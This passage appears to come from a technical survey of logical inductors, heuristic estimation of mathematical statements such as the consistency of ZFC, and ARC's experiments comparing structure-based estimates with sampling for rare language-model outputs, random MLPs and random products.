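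Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that the prices converge. They also state a theorem that the price approaches a dollar if some program playing the Verifier beats every program playing the Falsifier, and zero if some program playing the Falsifier beats every program playing the Verifier. They connect this with constructivism, the view that a mathematical statement is true only if there is a method for establishing it. They acknowledge that the theorem gives no price for sentences where neither side has a winning program.

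The theorem seems too strong even for Π₂ sentences. If such a sentence is true, a Verifier that searches until it finds a suitable m always wins. If it is false, a Falsifier wins by naming an n that has none. One side therefore always has a winning program, so the prices would converge to the truth value of every Π₂ sentence. But a program can compute the prices, so the halting argument rules this out. The problem appears to be that the rules let a player pass while it works out a move, so a losing player can pass forever and keep the winner from being paid. A deadline would prevent this, but it would also defeat honest players whose searches took too long.

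### Whether the axioms are consistent

If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency. The sentence expressing its consistency is Π₁, since it states that no number encodes a proof of a contradiction in Peano arithmetic.

Let f be any computable function, however fast it grows. The probability that a logical inductor for Peano arithmetic assigns on day n to "no proof of a contradiction in Peano arithmetic has f(n) or fewer symbols" approaches 1 as n increases. The same is true for proofs in any other consistent theory with a computable list of axioms, including much stronger ones such as ZFC, if ZFC is consistent.

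Garrabrant and colleagues call these two results unimpressive on their own, because a program that assumed every theory was consistent until it found a contradiction would achieve them too. An inductor also learns to recognize inconsistent theories. If an efficient program lists theories that are all inconsistent, the inductor's day-n price for "the nth theory is inconsistent" approaches a dollar as n grows, even if the shortest proofs of a contradiction are far too long to find by that day.

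The probability of the unrestricted statement that Peano arithmetic is consistent never reaches 1, because non-dogmatism keeps some probability for its negation. The axioms have models containing "non-standard" numbers, which are larger than all the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. In some of these models, a non-standard number counts as the code of a proof of a contradiction. The deductive process never proves anything that rules these models out. A reasoner who wants certainty can condition on consistency as a new axiom, but will then be unsure whether the enlarged theory is consistent.

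By contrast, Christiano and colleagues think a reasonable heuristic estimator would probably presume that any set of axioms is inconsistent until something in their structure suggested otherwise. There are infinitely many possible proofs in ZFC, and if each has some independent chance of reaching a contradiction, one of them almost surely will. If ZFC is consistent and no argument can overturn the presumption, the estimator will always assign probability 0 to the true statement that ZFC is consistent, so it is not heuristically sound.

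One possible argument that ZFC is consistent uses the way it builds sets. The construction starts from the empty set and repeatedly collects all the subsets of what it has so far, through infinitely many stages. If it reaches a stage closed under all the operations ZFC allows, that stage is a model of the axioms, so they cannot contradict each other. Such a stage exists if there is an inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size too large to reach from smaller ones by these operations. ZFC can describe the construction but, if it is consistent, cannot prove that the construction reaches such a stage. Christiano and colleagues say they have no idea whether an inaccessible cardinal is heuristically plausible.

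The other possibility is for the estimator to rely on arguments that it has established to exist but has not been given. Löb's theorem does not obviously forbid this. Testing either possibility requires a working estimator. Christiano and colleagues therefore regard the consistency of strong axiom systems as the best candidate they know for a mathematical regularity without an explanation.

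## Structural estimates tested against sampling in neural networks

Researchers can use neural networks to test whether an estimate deduced from a network's structure can be as accurate as one based on sampling, for the same amount of computing. They run the network on billions of inputs to find the right answer, then see how close each method gets with far less computing. None of these experiments includes a logical inductor, which would be much too slow, so they provide no evidence about how well one would do.

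Most of this work comes from the Alignment Research Center, or ARC for short.

### Rare outputs of small language models

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate how often a particular token would get the highest score on random inputs. They call this low probability estimation. Plain sampling fails for events much rarer than 1 in n, because n random inputs will almost never produce one.

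They used three small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with one, two and four layers. They devised eight kinds of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or Spanish words, and drew each token independently. For each model and kind of input, they ran the model 2³² (about 4.3 billion) times and chose up to 256 tokens that ranked first between once in 100,000 runs and once in a billion. Each estimation method could use about 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs. In that many runs, a one-in-a-million token has only about a 6% chance of ranking first at all.

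Two of the methods use importance sampling. They draw inputs from a new distribution that makes the target token more likely, and give each success less weight to compensate. A success on an input that is 1,000 times as likely under the new distribution counts for a thousandth. One method adjusts the probability of each input token separately. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, so it can find tokens that matter only in combination.

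The other two methods extrapolate from values inside the model. The main one, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), records the 512 numbers from which the model calculates its final scores for each of 65,536 random inputs. It splits each record into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample. It then presumes that the parts are also independent and pairs every first part with every second part, which gives 2³² synthetic records. The estimate is the share of these records in which the target token scores highest. The simpler method fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

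If the true probability is p and the estimate is q, the penalty is p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. An exact answer costs nothing, an estimate ten times too high costs about 1.4, and one ten times too low costs about 6.7. The average penalties were as follows:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
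| Importance sampling, token by token | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The constant guess stands in for plain sampling, which would return 0 for nearly every token. QLD did better than the constant guess but worse than importance sampling. It had the lowest penalty in only one of the 24 combinations of model and input, the one-layer model with Spanish words. Its lead over the constant guess fell from 0.80 with one layer to 0.46 with four.

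When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples, its score improved but levelled off short of importance sampling's. They attribute the shortfall to a poor independence assumption. Uncorrelated quantities can still be strongly dependent, as a standard normal variable and its square are.

QLD is also only partly deductive, because it treats the internal values on 65,536 observed inputs as typical of the rest. Its worse performance therefore counts against one shortcut more than against deductive estimation in general. Importance sampling has a weakness too, because it has to find inputs that produce the rare output. If a network computed the hash function SHA-256, nobody could find an input that produces a chosen output, but treating the outputs as random would immediately give a good estimate of that output's probability.

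*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) gives another reason for caution about the ranking. Wu and Hilton's penalty is infinite for an estimate of 0, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know outside a test. Parulekar and Liu compared the methods on the same models and kinds of input, using a penalty that stays finite at 0. Importance sampling often returned 0 for the rarest tokens, while QLD tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.

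They also introduced a method that fits a distribution to the model's internal values and approaches the rare event in stages. For example, it might treat a one-in-ten-million event as seven successive one-in-ten events. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, this method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model, so importance sampling was no longer the best method. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, QLD beat the new method because QLD's errors were mostly overestimates. The new method is also a hybrid, since it starts from observed internal values. Even the "true" probabilities are imprecise for the rarest tokens, because a one-in-a-billion token ranks first only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

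### Training a network on its estimated accuracy

In his thesis, Wu used a structural estimate to train a network to find the position of the second-largest number in a short list. For the list 0.2, 1.5, −0.5, 0.8, the answer is the fourth position. He used recurrent networks, which read the numbers one at a time and update a few internal values after each, and he kept them too small to be right every time.

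Training usually improves some score by making small changes to a network's weights, the adjustable numbers in its calculation. Accuracy on a sample of lists doesn't work as the score, because a tiny change to the weights almost never changes any of the answers. The usual substitute is cross-entropy, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the right answer. But a network can improve its cross-entropy while becoming less accurate. Suppose one network gives the right answer a probability of 0.51 on each of ten lists. It gets all ten right, and its cross-entropy is 0.67. Another gives the right answer 0.99 on nine lists and 0.40 on the tenth, where it gives a wrong answer a higher probability. It gets only nine right, but its cross-entropy is better, at 0.10.

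For lists of three numbers, Wu can calculate the accuracy exactly. Each list is treated as a point in space. Doubling all three numbers doesn't change the network's answer, so only the point's direction matters, and every direction is equally likely. The accuracy is therefore the share of a sphere's surface on which the network is right. The network's calculation divides the sphere into regions with straight edges, and Albert Girard's formula gives their areas from their angles. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the size of the network, so Wu also developed a faster approximation. Its estimate of accuracy responds to small changes in the weights, so it can be used for training.

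Networks trained on this estimate were often more accurate than networks trained only on cross-entropy. Wu considers this the first compelling case of a deductive estimator beating a standard machine learning technique. But some sampling-based estimates of accuracy did better still. The method also depends on a special feature of the task, that a modest number of flat boundaries separates the lists with different right answers.

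### Random networks without any samples

The clearest case of a structural estimate beating sampling is in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). (This is Wilson Wu, not the Gabriel Wu who wrote the thesis and the paper with Hilton.) A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, passes a list of n numbers through a series of layers, where n is the network's width. Each hidden layer forms n weighted sums of the numbers it receives and replaces any negative results with 0, an operation called ReLU. A last set of weighted sums gives the output. The researchers draw all the weights at random, then estimate the average output of that particular network when its inputs are independent standard normal variables.

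Monte Carlo sampling estimates a network's average output by running the network on N random inputs and averaging the results. The estimate's mean squared error is the variance of a single output divided by N, so halving the typical error takes four times as many runs.

Wu and colleagues use cumulant propagation, which Christiano and colleagues had proposed for arithmetic circuits. The method uses no sample inputs and tracks cumulants up to a chosen order K. The inputs have variance 1, and all other cumulants are 0. The rule for weighted sums is exact. In the first layer, each sum is normally distributed with mean 0 and a variance σ² of about 2, which we can calculate from the weights. After ReLU, its average is σ/√(2π), or about 0.56. In later layers the sums are no longer exactly normal, so the algorithm approximates ReLU with a polynomial and uses the tracked cumulants to correct for the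 difference.

The method needed a further correction to beat sampling. In a wide network, two different sums typically have a covariance of only about 1/√n, so terms that multiply several such covariances are tiny and the algorithm can drop them. But the variance of a single sum doesn't shrink as the network gets wider, so dropping terms that involve the same sum several times leaves an error that extra width can't remove. Wu and colleagues calculate these terms more carefully, and for odd K they also track one extra total. With both changes, the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ, whereas before it stopped falling as the width increased.

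They prove that for a fixed number of layers, and on average over the random weights, their best algorithm reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in time proportional to n/ε². Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², so the saving grows with the width n. The theorem assumes a small target error, with ε² no larger than about 1/n². It also covers only networks that use a polynomial in place of ReLU, though they expect it to extend to others.

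The experiments used ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and from 2 to 12 hidden layers. At width 256, sampling would need about 1,000 times as much arithmetic to match the error of the best versions of the structural method with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as much with four. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads its samples more evenly, improved on plain sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10. With eight hidden layers, the structural method began to do worse than sampling once K reached 4.

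Wu and colleagues also tested their structural algorithm on rare events by estimating how often a value in the last layer would exceed 3. Using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 sample runs, the algorithm had a relative error below 30% for probabilities around 1 in 570,000. Sampling with that budget is worse than guessing 0 once the probability drops below 1 in 5,695. The algorithm continued to beat every other method they tried down to almost 1 in 57 million. QLD was meant to provide the same advantage in language models, but it did not come first there.

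The comparison counts arithmetic operations and leaves out repeated work that better software could avoid. In the current implementation, minor operations take up most of the running time. ARC and the company AIcrowd have since launched a public contest to improve these algorithms.

The main limitation is that the guarantees assume random weights, which a network has only before training. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training on samples, perhaps because the guarantees no longer hold once the weights change. They also don't know whether a structural method can match sampling for very deep networks, or for a narrow network when the required error is very small.

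### Products of random factors

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* extends the approach to averages of the form

E[F(c₁, x) × F(c₂, x) × … × F(cₖ, x)],

where each cᵢ is random but known, and the average is over x. For example, suppose we cut a sphere with k random planes through its centre and choose one side of each. If F is 1 when x is on the chosen side and 0 otherwise, the average is the share of the sphere's surface on the chosen side of every plane. Other choices of F count the solutions to a random logic puzzle, or give the permanent of a random matrix.

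The method multiplies in one factor at a time. After each step it simplifies its description of the product so far, keeping the features likely to matter most for the remaining factors. The distribution of the factors determines which features those are. According to ARC, the estimates roughly match or beat sampling, up to logarithmic factors, for the planes and the logic puzzles. The estimates are further behind for permanents of matrices of 0s and 1s.

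The permanent of a 20 × 20 matrix with random entries of 1 and −1 is a sum of 20!, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, terms that are each 1 or −1. These terms are uncorrelated, so their average is typically within about 10⁻⁹ of 0. Guessing 0 is therefore far more accurate than estimating the average from a sample of a million terms, which would have a typical error of 10⁻³.

### The matching sampling principle

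In *Competing with sampling*, ARC conjectures that structural estimates can always be at least as accurate as sampling. It calls this the matching sampling principle. For any type of network, or any other program with adjustable parameters, there should be an estimator G that takes the parameters and an explanation π that is roughly as long as the parameters or shorter. Given the time it takes to run the program on N random inputs, G should have a mean squared error no greater than that of sampling. G must also be "mechanistic", which is close to what this debate otherwise calls deductive.

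In the version stated so far, π could contain the answer. The full version therefore gives the program a second input that determines the question. G has to do well on average over randomly chosen questions with the same π, and a short π can't list all the answers.

ARC defends the principle with a circuit that takes 100 bits and returns 0 or 1. Suppose a simple presumption of independence gives an average output of 50%, but the true average is 49%. About 10,000 random runs would reveal the difference. Over 2¹⁰⁰ unrelated inputs, such a gap could not arise by chance, so it must have a cause. Perhaps parts of the circuit share inputs, in which case π can include the connection. Or perhaps only the first ten bits matter, and 1s are slightly less common among their 1,024 combinations. Then π can include the fact that the other bits are irrelevant, and G can try the combinations. If G has time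 for only 512 of them, it will do only slightly better than sampling, so the principle requires G only to match sampling.

The conjecture is bold but not yet precise. Wu and colleagues point out that it would let one estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about the rules and the programs' strategies, without having them play. But nobody has defined "mechanistic", and without that requirement the conjecture would be trivial, because G could just take samples. ARC offers the informal rule that one should never assume unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. This rule applies to a network's internals as well as its outputs, so QLD would break it.

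Random networks and random products support the principle only when π can be empty, because random weights contain no structure to point out. Trained networks are harder because training could make high-order cumulants the largest ones, and dropping them would then ruin the estimate. In 2025, ARC was working on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the second set of weights was trained. It could supply the necessary information as π, but had not finished working out how to calculate the estimate from it efficiently. ARC later acknowledged that it did not fully understand any non-trivial problem in which someone has to supply the structure, and that continued failure to find one it did understand would be a serious warning sign.

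### Do logic and statistics belong in one theory?

A more basic objection is that heuristic arguments combine logical and statistical reasoning only in name. Simple models with independent parts work surprisingly well in both number theory and statistics, but this may only show that simple models are often good, not that one theory contains both proofs and statistical assumptions. In any particular case, someone either proves that two quantities are nearly independent, which is ordinary mathematics, or assumes it, which is ordinary modelling. On this view, the twin prime argument happens to use a little of each and is no evidence for a common framework.

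The best reply starts from the no-coincidence principle, the principle that every surprising regularity in a circuit has a reason. If so, some of the reasons will be proofs and others will be statistical. A circuit that searches for a counterexample to a theorem, and returns 1 only if it finds one, always returns 0 because the theorem is true. A circuit that returns 1 only when 100 thoroughly scrambled bits are all 0 will almost always return 0, for a statistical reason. A third circuit could combine these two and return 1 if either does. Explaining why it almost always returns 0 requires both kinds of reason in one argument, so a general method would need rules for combining them. This reply depends on the no-coincidence principle, which is unproved.

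ARC adds that a presumption of independence is a starting point that further arguments can correct. For example, to estimate the share of numbers below 2³⁰ that have an even number of prime factors, we can treat the numbers as independent coin tosses. This gives 50%, with a typical error of about 0.0015 percentage points. The Riemann hypothesis implies that in the long run such errors are hardly larger than coin tosses would produce. In ARC's view, if the presumption of independence were wrong here, there would be a reason, and an estimator given that reason could correct its estimate. A critic can reply that this again assumes the no-coincidence principle.

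The experiments address only part of this dispute. Cumulant propagation alternates exact algebra with the presumption that high-order cumulants are negligible, and in wide random networks it needs less compute than sampling to reach the same accuracy. That is good evidence that combining the two kinds of reasoning can be useful. But Wu and colleagues used ordinary mathematics to prove that the presumption is accurate for random weights, as the critic would expect. None of these experiments required an estimator to accept an argument from someone else, weigh it against a conflicting one, or revise an estimate after receiving a proof. A common framework would need rules for those tasks.
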